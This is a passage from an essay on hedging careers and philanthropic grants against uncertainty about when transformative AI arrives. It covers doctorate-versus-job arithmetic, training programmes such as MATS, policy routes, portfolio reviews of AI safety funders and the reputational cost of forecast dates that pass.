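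People are also far less interchangeable than dollars, because they are good at different things. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says in its undated primer *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* that people can probably achieve at least ten times more in a path that really suits them. The primer gives no data for this figure, but if fit matters even half that much, it can easily outweigh a disagreement about timelines.

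A field can hedge while each of its members specialises, much as small donors can each back one scenario. Ord recommends this division of labour in his interview with Wiblin. He thinks people who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

### A five-year doctorate or a job now

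Suppose a student has two offers for January 2027, a five-year doctorate in AI safety and a job at a safety organisation. The doctorate would finish at the end of 2031. If Middle's probability is spread evenly over its ten years, the chance that transformative AI arrives before then is Early's probability plus a fifth of Middle's. For forecaster A, that is 50 + 6 = 56 per cent.

In the simplest calculation, the doctorate is worthless if AI arrives before the student finishes it, and the job is worth the same whenever AI arrives. A student who believes A should then choose the doctorate only if finishing it in time would be worth at least 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as much as the job.

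This leaves out much, including the five years of work the student gives up. A fuller version counts the years of useful work each path offers before transformative AI arrives or 2039 ends, whichever comes first. Under the pooled forecast, someone who starts work in 2027 can expect 8.63 such years, of which 4.56 come after 2031. If the student did nothing useful during the doctorate, each year after it would have to be worth 8.63 / 4.56 = 1.9 times as much as a year in the job for the doctorate to match the job.

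| Invented forecast | Chance that AI arrives first | Simplest sum | Counting years, no useful work during the doctorate | Counting years, half as much useful work as in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 27% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| C | 10% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Pooled | 31% | 1.45 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The last column is probably the most realistic, since doctoral students do research. It also nearly removes the disagreement between the forecasters. A student who expects the doctorate to double their later productivity should take it even if A is right, and one who expects a gain of 20 per cent should take the job even if C is right. The gain has to be measured against a colleague who has spent those five years learning on the job, so doubling is harder than it sounds. But work continues after 2039 if AI hasn't arrived, and counting those years would lower the threshold,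 especially for C.

The result fits an older online post, *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, which argues that students learn more by asking how well a particular doctorate suits them than by studying forecasts. One reader with fairly short timelines disagreed. They thought somewhat fewer people should start doctorates and that the post would encourage more people to start them.

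Crowding makes the doctorate less attractive. If a year's work after 2031 is worth only half as much as a year's work now because many more people will be doing it, the figures in the last column rise to those in the column before. One career adviser estimates that the AI safety field has grown about thirtyfold in eight years, so crowding is a realistic worry. But growth can also make experienced researchers more valuable if most newcomers are juniors who need direction. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a doctorate from one of the ten best machine learning programmes puts someone on track to lead research.

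A doctorate that finishes too late may still have some value. According to the 80,000 Hours primer, unusually good opportunities are likely to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives. If a late doctorate kept 30 per cent of its value, the threshold in the simplest calculation would fall from 2.3 to 1.6 for A, and from 1.45 to 1.3 for the pooled forecast.

### Ord's case for long projects and the case for immediate work

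Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he believed there was no time to write another. In his Forethought essay, he says he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting from planning to a year or more after publication. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book would keep 80 per cent of the value he would otherwise expect. To be worth writing, it would only have to be 1.25 times as good as the alternative before accounting for that risk.

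Ord's other examples are about compounding growth. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate more, and over 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found and which now has hundreds of practitioners. In the Wiblin interview, Ord accepts that the risk of early AI might cut a five-year project's expected value by as much as half, but thinks this matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

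These are all successes, and the people behind them began when AI was further away. Many books and new organisations have almost no effect, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether theirs will succeed. Ord's general estimate is more cautious. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would remain the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. He also concedes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and he thinks this is sometimes a stronger reason for direct work than the risk of being late.

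One reader of the essay replied that most people should nonetheless focus on short timelines. The reader put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. A five-year project that lost half its value would have to be twice as good as the alternative, which is within the range Ord already accepts.

The rest of the reader's case is that early scenarios offer more leverage, partly because it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. If work in the next five years has twice the leverage of later work, the long project has to be four times as good, and far fewer would meet that standard. The two sides therefore disagree less about dates than they appear to. A student choosing between them should focus on whether the leverage claim is true of their own field. The claim is more plausible for someone who could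 test a company's models next month than for someone who would spend the next two years learning how.

### Starting out

The 80,000 Hours primer suggests that people under 24 should usually concentrate on career capital (skills, connections and credentials), people over 30 should mostly use the skills they have, and those between 25 and 30 could do either. It advises beginners to try for an entry-level job or fellowship. If they can't get one, it suggests spending one to three years building a useful skill. The evidence it cites on AI progress stops around the end of 2024, so the advice was not a response to this year's shorter forecasts.

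Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gave similar advice in an interview that Qureshi recorded on 7 May 2026. As time passes, a young person becomes more able to help, but each person's work has less leverage because AI becomes less neglected. Todd says the best date to aim for is where the rising curve of ability crosses the falling curve of leverage. Strictly, the best date is when the product of ability and leverage is highest, since where the curves cross depends on the units used for each.

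Suppose a student's ability grows by 40 per cent a year and leverage falls by 15 per cent. Aiming one year later multiplies the student's impact by 1.40 × 0.85 = 1.19, before allowing for how likely each date is. For an established official whose ability grows by only 5 per cent a year, the multiplier is 0.89. The student should therefore aim later and the official should act now, even if they agree about when AI will arrive.

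The primer also says that spending a year to become 30 per cent more productive is probably worthwhile. If the dates were certain, the training would increase total output as long as the useful period, including the year of training, lasted more than about 4.3 years. The primer assumes a period of 4 to 15 years, so at the bottom of that range the training is a slight loss. If we count expected years of work to the end of 2039, as in the doctorate example, a year of training has to raise later productivity by 19 per cent under forecast A, 12.5 per cent under the pooled forecast and 10 per cent under C. Many one-year courses could achieve even the 19 per cent gain, but very few could raise productivity by as much as a five-year doctorate needs to.

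### What the training programmes show

Short research programmes are the main alternative to a degree. MATS, one of the best known, places people with experienced AI safety researchers for 12 weeks. For summer 2026 it offered a $15,000 stipend, housing and meals. About three quarters of its fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, so the training often takes 9 to 15 months in total.

MATS says that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) gave an earlier figure of 78 per cent, but only 46 per cent of alumni had answered. The share among all alumni could therefore have been anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90 per cent, if all of them did.

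People can work in AI safety without having a secure job. MATS reports that 61 per cent of the fellows who continued after one 2024 programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and 33 per cent were pursuing independent research. It also found that 54 per cent of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey had applied for a job and got past the first interview. MATS listed three alumni working on AI capabilities, including training Anthropic's models, which some people who want to reduce AI risk would consider harmful.

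An applicant can't tell from this what the programme would do for them. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers, according to an analysis of MATS admissions. People who can pass that selection process might well have found work in AI safety anyway, and there is no comparison with similar people who were turned down. A 2025 survey with 123 replies over-represents successful alumni, according to the same analysis. In their replies, 32 alumni said MATS had helped them gain better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections.

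An average applicant has about a 5 per cent chance of an offer. It makes sense to apply, because an application takes little effort, but not to turn down a doctorate or resign from a job expecting to get in.

### Changing careers with experience

Experienced people can often skip formal training. The 80,000 Hours primer recommends that they spend 20 to 200 hours reading and talking to people in the field, then start applying. If their applications fail, it recommends asking people in the field how to spend the next 3 to 12 months. According to 80,000 Hours, a strong software engineer can apply for some research jobs immediately, even without a machine learning background.

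Todd told 80,000 Hours listeners that many people have made dramatic career changes within months, but acknowledged that many of the jobs are very competitive. He suggests asking employers what would give a candidate the best chance of getting a particular job in three months' time. Organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours often said their biggest shortage was in operations, which includes management, hiring and accounting. An accountant with fifteen years' experience may therefore be able to help in Early by changing employer but not profession.

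MacAskill and Taylor advise this same group, experienced people who can start immediately, to consider early scenarios. But they usually have more to lose by moving, such as a senior salary or a position of influence. Someone who already advises a minister may do more good by learning about AI and staying put. Those who can't move can give money instead. Todd recalls METR saying that it had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter.

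### Policy careers

Routes into policy work can be very fast or very slow. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes someone who expected to need a few years of preparation but found an AI policy job three months after leaving software engineering. The author warns that the story might not generalise, and says that getting in so quickly involved some trade-offs.

The slow route is to rise through a government. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years reaching an influential position could help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. The chance that transformative AI arrives before the end of 2036 is 71 per cent for A, 46 per cent for the pooled forecast and 22.5 per cent for C. The simplest calculation assumes the slow route achieves nothing if AI arrives first. To match immediate work, the position must then let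 someone help 3.4, 1.85 or 1.3 times as much, respectively.

A tenfold gain in influence passes all three tests, but only people who reach the top get it. Suppose one in ten of those who try becomes ten times as influential, and the rest end up no more influential than a new graduate. The average gain is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 times, which is barely enough under the pooled forecast and far too little under A. An official who is already being promoted quickly has much better odds of reaching the top than a graduate choosing between a ministry and a think tank.

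People can also move between these routes. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy at Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, then moved into AI ethics and policy. She later led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her general policy experience would have been useful even if AI progress had stalled. A policy specialist whose value depends on contacts in the current administration is making a narrower bet, because most of them may be out of office by 2035.

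### When AI automates the work people train for

The student's research skills may lose their value before transformative AI arrives. The AI Futures Project now expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027, the first year of the hypothetical doctorate. If that forecast is right, the student will spend most of the degree learning to do research that AI already does better.

Todd expects the value of many skills to rise before it falls. When AI takes over part of a job, the rest becomes the bottleneck, and people who can do it are worth more. Software engineers who manage AI agents report being busier, because somebody has to review all the code. The decline could then come suddenly. In Todd's illustration, AI does 0.5 per cent of a job in the first year and improves eightfold each year, so it does 4 per cent in the second year, 32 per cent in the third and nearly everything in the fourth. Real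 jobs may not follow a smooth curve, but the example shows why a student can't safely assume that a skill in demand at enrolment will still be in demand at graduation.

Todd advises people to look for skills that are hard to automate fully, that complement AI, that others can't learn quickly, and that produce something society could use much more of. He also advises them to consider what pays well now. He doubts that a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber instead, because the pay gap between the two may take a long time to close.

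Ord adds a reason to value experience. In the Wiblin interview, he suggests that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, without the relationships, trust and practical knowledge that senior jobs require. He thinks AI could take from six months to 20 years to acquire them, depending on the job. This favours careers that depend on trust, such as diplomacy, over those that mainly involve writing code.

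He also points out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. A student who delegates every experiment may finish sooner but be worse at judging whether the results are right, the skill Todd expects to become scarce.

### Hedging within one career

The easiest hedge is to learn something useful in several scenarios. For example, a security engineer can protect AI models in 2028 and hospitals in 2045. The 80,000 Hours primer recommends skills such as information security, policy, communications and organisation building, partly because they make people more employable in general.

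It also helps to commit in stages. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says that bachelor's and master's degrees tend to use time more efficiently than doctorates, and that it is sometimes worth starting a doctorate without finishing it. Leaving a doctorate is usually easier than getting into one, which is a reason to accept a place. But expecting AI too late is a harder mistake to correct than expecting it too early. A student who expected it too early still has time to train, but one who finds out that AI is close only when it arrives can't go back and do the urgent work.

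If the university will hold the place for a year, the hypothetical student can try the job first. Deferring raises the chance that transformative AI arrives before graduation by only 3 percentage points, under both A and the pooled forecast. It also gives the student a year of useful work and lets them find out whether research suits them. Deferring is less attractive if the supervisor might leave or the funding might disappear.

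Review dates stop a temporary choice from becoming permanent by default. The primer suggests trying an option for 3 to 12 months before reassessing it. A doctoral student could set a review for the end of the second year, with three years left, and write down in advance what would justify leaving, such as a job offer with much more influence or a large change in the forecasts. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the simplest calculation under the pooled forecast is that finishing has to be worth 1.2 times as much as leaving, compared with 1.45 at the start. Under A, the threshold falls from 2.3 to 1.5. A student who was right to start should therefore usually finish, unless something other than the date has changed.

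Savings make all of this easier, because someone with six months' living costs saved can afford to take a short programme or turn down an unsuitable job. Spending a pension on the assumption that AI will soon make it irrelevant is a large personal bet on Early, and only a small part of that money buys extra influence over AI.

### The personal cost of a wrong bet

Someone who starts a ten-year training path and sees AI arrive in the ninth year will feel foolish. Ord thinks people give this feeling too much weight. According to the summary of his interview with Wiblin, feeling like a "chump" isn't the same as having made the wrong decision in expectation. He considers choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact a common mistake about timelines.

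Ord is right about regret, but acting on a wrong forecast can also do practical harm. Unlike a philanthropist whose grant fails, someone who leaves university in 2027 to campaign about AI could have no degree, no savings and a reputation for false alarms by 2035. Losing an income also hurts most people more than gaining the same amount helps them. People choosing a career can reasonably accept somewhat less expected impact in return for a tolerable life if their forecast is wrong, particularly if they have children or can't rely on family for money.

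The 80,000 Hours primer plays down these drawbacks, saying that five years spent learning about AI most likely won't set anyone back because they can probably return to their previous path. That is plausible for a software engineer or a civil servant on leave, but less so for a surgeon, whose skills would fade, or for someone who gives up a scholarship that the university won't offer again. The primer does recommend that everyone make a backup plan in case AGI takes much longer or never arrives, and it warns that thinking about existential risk every day can be overwhelming.

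80,000 Hours has a stake in this advice. When it decided to concentrate on AI, it acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not succeed. If the bet fails, the organisation can change its strategy, but the people it advised can't recover the years they spent following that advice.

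## Checking whether a portfolio is really hedged

A funder can choose sensible weights and still end up with projects that are useful in only one kind of future. Projects run late, and grants that look different may all depend on the same thing going right. A funder should therefore compare its actual portfolio with its intended weights, perhaps once a year.

### A review in six steps

1. Write down the intended share for each scenario, and the forecasts behind it, before looking at the grants.
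2. Label each grant with the scenario it is meant for. List any other scenarios where it would help separately, to avoid counting the same dollar twice.
3. Write down when the results must be ready and when they realistically will be. Relabel any grant that will miss its date.
4. List what each grant needs in order to work, including where its future funding will come from.
5. Add up the money for each scenario and compare the totals with the intended shares.
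6. Assume that the most common requirement fails, and add up what is left.

The third step requires a deadline for each grant, which may differ from the date when someone declares that AGI exists. When a reader of Ord's Forethought essay asked him for a measurable milestone, Ord replied that he forecasts transformative AI mainly to learn the date by which his work must have had its effect. If he forecast a measurable milestone instead, such as AI that can do 99 per cent of remote jobs, he would also need to forecast how that milestone relates to the deadline.

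The invented funder's staff might start with this list.

| Invented grant | Amount | Staff's label | Ready by | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | $10m | Early | Mid-2028 | A government that will use the plans |
| Security institute | $15m | Early | 2031, after delays | Access to AI companies |
| Independent testing of models | $30m | Middle | 2031 | Access to AI companies |
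| Doctoral programme | $25m | Late | 2032 | Jobs for its graduates |
| Long-term study of companies' models | $20m | Late | 2039 | Access to AI companies |

By the staff's labels, the portfolio is split 25, 30 and 45 per cent between Early, Middle and Late, which matches the pooled weights exactly. But the institute will open too late to help in Early, so its money belongs under Middle, and the true split is 10, 45 and 45. The result of the sixth step is more worrying, because grants worth $65 million need access to AI companies. If the companies refuse, the funder has $10 million of useful work for Early, $25 million for Late and nothing for Middle.

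A shared requirement doesn't change any single grant's chance of success, but it matters even to a risk-neutral funder when returns diminish. Suppose four projects each have a 50 per cent chance of working, and the first success is worth 10 units of good and each further one is worth 2. If all four depend on the same condition and so succeed or fail together, they achieve 16 units half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 8. If their chances are independent, at least one works 94 per cent of the time and the average is 11.5.

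### Who funds AI safety

Public records allow a partial review of AI safety philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives its totals for technical safety, security and building up the field in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The other figures below come from the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest that describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

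| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | Over $1bn | Its own projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Inferred from its growth in the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Inferred from its plan to give $1bn across all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of its planned range of $20–40m |
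| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | Expected size of its first round |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 per cent of the table's total in 2025 and 56 per cent in 2026. These shares are approximate because funders sometimes give through one another, so the same dollar can appear twice. The bulletin also puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, based on a different selection of its public grants.

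The funders differ in what they support. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, prioritizes restrictions on AI such as speed limits and off-switches. Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. None of these totals separates money meant for an early arrival of advanced AI from money meant for a late one.

Coefficient Giving comes closest to answering that question. Claire Zabel started a team there last year to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams work by theme and "hedge across different possible timelines". The post gives no budget for Zabel's team, so outsiders can't tell how much the organisation spends on Early.

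It does describe four recent grants, worth about $308 million in total. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, received $160 million. Redwood Research is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

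Any labels for these grants are guesses. The money for Redwood and Epoch should run out by about the end of 2029, so both organisations will probably produce something in time for Early. The institute has to recruit people before they can start, so it seems better suited to Middle or Late. The grants other than Epoch's, which total about $240 million or 78 per cent of the money, depend mainly on technical research finding ways to make AI safer and on AI companies using them. Redwood's work on AI control, which aims to limit the harm from AI systems that nobody can trust, at least covers the possibility that alignment fails. However, Coefficient Giving chose these grants as examples, and its other grants may have a different balance.

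### How to count the Anthropic pledges

The pledges from Anthropic's founders and staff should go in a separate column until charities receive the money. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. At November's offer price, the pledges were worth $112 billion, but Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* stresses that the published totals are possible future values and have not been paid out.

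The founders also haven't said how much will go to AI safety. If they gave the field 1 per cent of the $112 billion in one year, that would be more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A reviewer could reasonably record $0 for now and write a plan in case the money arrives.

More donors would not necessarily mean more varied bets. Transformer expects much of the money to go to alignment research, evaluations and practical governance, and little to groups such as PauseAI. Many people at the organisations likely to receive it also share the outlook of Anthropic's staff. Some organisations will turn the money down to protect their independence. METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch accepts money from large AI companies.

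The pledges also depend on the price of AI shares, and other donors' funds may too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, are heavily exposed to AI. Chen also asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft reported that Claude had estimated 10 per cent, but the commenter would have guessed higher.

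The public evidence on whether Moskovitz is hedged is mixed. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, had about $21 billion in his personal fortune and their foundation combined, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Their Anthropic stake, which they had moved into a non-profit, was worth about $500 million in November 2025, or a little over 2 per cent of that total. The stake has probably grown a lot since then, and their other technology shares could also fall in an AI crash.

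A crash in AI shares would do the most damage to money meant for Late. If the invented funder kept its $45 million for Late in those shares and they fell by 80 per cent because progress had stalled, it would have $9 million left when Late had just become more likely.

### Is the field betting on early AI?

In his essay, Ord says he thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge more against early AI. He also thinks that people already working on AI risk hedge strongly, and may even be betting on an early date.

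The first claim is well supported. Tuna told Forbes India that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable. Even if the figure were only $200 billion, the funders in the table would be spending less than 1 per cent of that. The comparison leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety, so it isn't conclusive on its own. But The Future Society has pointed out that the US has no federal plan for an AI emergency, which is hard to explain if officials take Early seriously.

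There is less evidence for the second claim. Ord notes that calls for work on very short timelines are much more common than calls for work on long ones, but a field's public arguments may not match its budgets. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. It says it is giving more because it expects many new donors, and organisations need time to grow before they can use the money well, so the increase may not be just a bet on Early. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if the technology arrives late.

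In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) described a "diversified approach to AI giving" that favours work likely to help in many futures. The CEO, Alexander Berger, said that leaders were paying more attention to short timelines. He also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would focus on creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. This is consistent with a hedge that has been shifting towards shorter timelines.

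Readers who replied to Ord's essay disagreed with him in opposite directions. One thought the field spends too much on solving alignment and too little on delaying advanced AI. This reader considers a pause the best response to short timelines, because researchers are less likely to solve alignment in less time. If that is right, some alignment grants are counted under the wrong scenario. For example, a research programme that needs ten years doesn't help in Early, even if its staff work urgently.

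The reader who wanted most people to focus on short timelines wouldn't see a bet on early AI as a mistake. The counterargument this reader took most seriously was that much of the field's work should aim to improve the future in ways that go beyond avoiding catastrophe, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. The reader rejected both claims at the time but was very unsure.

The records don't show that the field is betting on early AI, but they are too vague to rule it out. Large funders could settle much of this question by publishing the date by which they expect each grant to produce results.

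### Signs that a hedge has failed

The easiest way to spot a shared assumption is to ask what single piece of news would damage the most grants. Leicht's July 2026 essay *The Flood* describes such a case in American AI policy. He argues that a handful of advocacy groups with similar tactics dominate AI safety work in Washington, so new donors would have to either give nothing or put more money into the same approach, which could provoke a backlash. He recommends building a wider range of groups before the money arrives.

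Several funders can also be making the same bet. FAR.AI, a research organisation, received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters that included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). This makes FAR.AI safer if one of them withdraws, but they all lose their bet if its research fails.

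Token grants are harder to recognise, because a small sum can be enough if it has time to grow. Coefficient Giving's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019. The first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and MATS now trains around 100 people at a time. A similar grant today might be excellent for Late but useless for Early. A grant may be a token one if nobody can say what the money would achieve by its deadline.

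People can also use "uncertainty" to defend whichever forecast they already prefer, for example by saying that nobody knows when AI will arrive and then funding only work for 2028, or only work for 2050. A reviewer can expose this by calculating the leverage that the budget implies. If the invented funder gives Early 80 per cent of its money but only a 25 per cent chance, then with logarithmic returns and no other funders, it must believe that effort has 12 times as much leverage in Early as elsewhere. The 12 comes from dividing the odds of the money (4 to 1) by the odds of the forecast (1 to 3). The staff may be able to defend that number, but they should know they are relying on it.

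Another failure is to leave the shares unchanged when the forecasts change. Berger admits in his letter that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and each year it didn't, so he now treats continued fast progress as the default. A funder can catch this failure by keeping a dated record of its forecasts next to its budget. If the pooled chance of Early has risen from 25 to 35 per cent and the budget for Early hasn't changed, someone should explain why.

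The opposite mistake is to move money after every impressive new model. Berger jokes that timelines seem to get longer in summer and shorter in winter. Suppose the invented funder moves $10 million to Early projects each winter and back to Late projects each summer, and every move wastes 10 per cent on cancelled contracts and new hiring. After one year it has $8.1 million left. If the staff can predict that they will reverse a change, they shouldn't make it. Fixed review dates help, as long as the funder also has triggers for an earlier review when news can't wait.

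### When one funder sets the field's bet

If one funder provides more than half of a field's money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a large share of AI safety philanthropy and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. The funder also influences decisions it doesn't make itself. The essay *two coefficient givings beat one twice as big* describes strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan.

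Decisions inside large funders can also rest with very few people. The recruitment post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This speeds up decisions, which is valuable if A is right, but it also gives more weight to a few people's views on timelines.

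A second large funder would help to catch errors, but it would also have drawbacks. In the invented example of two $50 million funders, one believing A and the other C, each concentrated on what the other neglected, and both expected to do less good than if they had agreed on a joint plan. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, is meant to let funders coordinate while keeping their judgements separate. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi explains that each participant states how much they value additional money for each organisation. Participants then take turns giving to the best remaining opportunity by their own estimates, and those who like the same project share the cost. thezvi is one of the platform's paid evaluators. A first round of about $20 million is only 2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

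The imbalance may shrink on its own. Berger said in July that he didn't expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new money arrives, KSL reports. That depends on whether the new donors make their own decisions or hand them to the same advisers.

### The cost of a date that passes

Preparing for an early date can damage a funder's reputation if the date passes. Ord expects this to happen in 2027, because many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although it was meant as an illustration. He thinks that in a longer timeline, people who worry about AI risk may have lost much of their influence because the public considers their ideas discredited.

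Readers of his essay argued about whether the year in the title was a mistake. One would have preferred a date between 2028 and 2030, thinking the public would dismiss the authors as always wrong once 2027 had passed. A co-author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Another reader argued that it can be prudent to warn people of a serious danger that may come sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50 per cent. The argument isn't over, because Lifland's group again expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

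Staying silent can also do harm, and a rough calculation can weigh that against the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a public warning that names 2029 would lead to preparations worth 100 units of good if AI arrives by then. If it doesn't, people will trust later warnings less, a loss of 40 units. With a 25 per cent chance of Early, the warning is worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 40 = −5 units, so the invented funder should stay silent. Now suppose the funder instead gives a one-in-four chance that AI arrives by the end of 2029. Fewer people act, so the benefit falls to 80 units, but the loss from reduced trust falls to 10. The warning is then worth 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 10 = 12.5 units.

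Audiences tend to remember the year and forget the probability. Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the dates by which the chance reaches 25, 50 and 75 per cent, but the person who had asked for advice thought this would confuse most people.

A funder can also choose preparations that don't depend on the public believing in a date. Emergency planning and better security attract little attention, and a hospital that has fixed its software by 2029 has no reason to feel misled if transformative AI hasn't arrived. Public campaigns carry more of the risk, so they need the most careful wording. The invented funder could publish its pooled forecast now, so that if 2029 ends without transformative AI, it can point out that it had given that outcome a 75 per cent chance.
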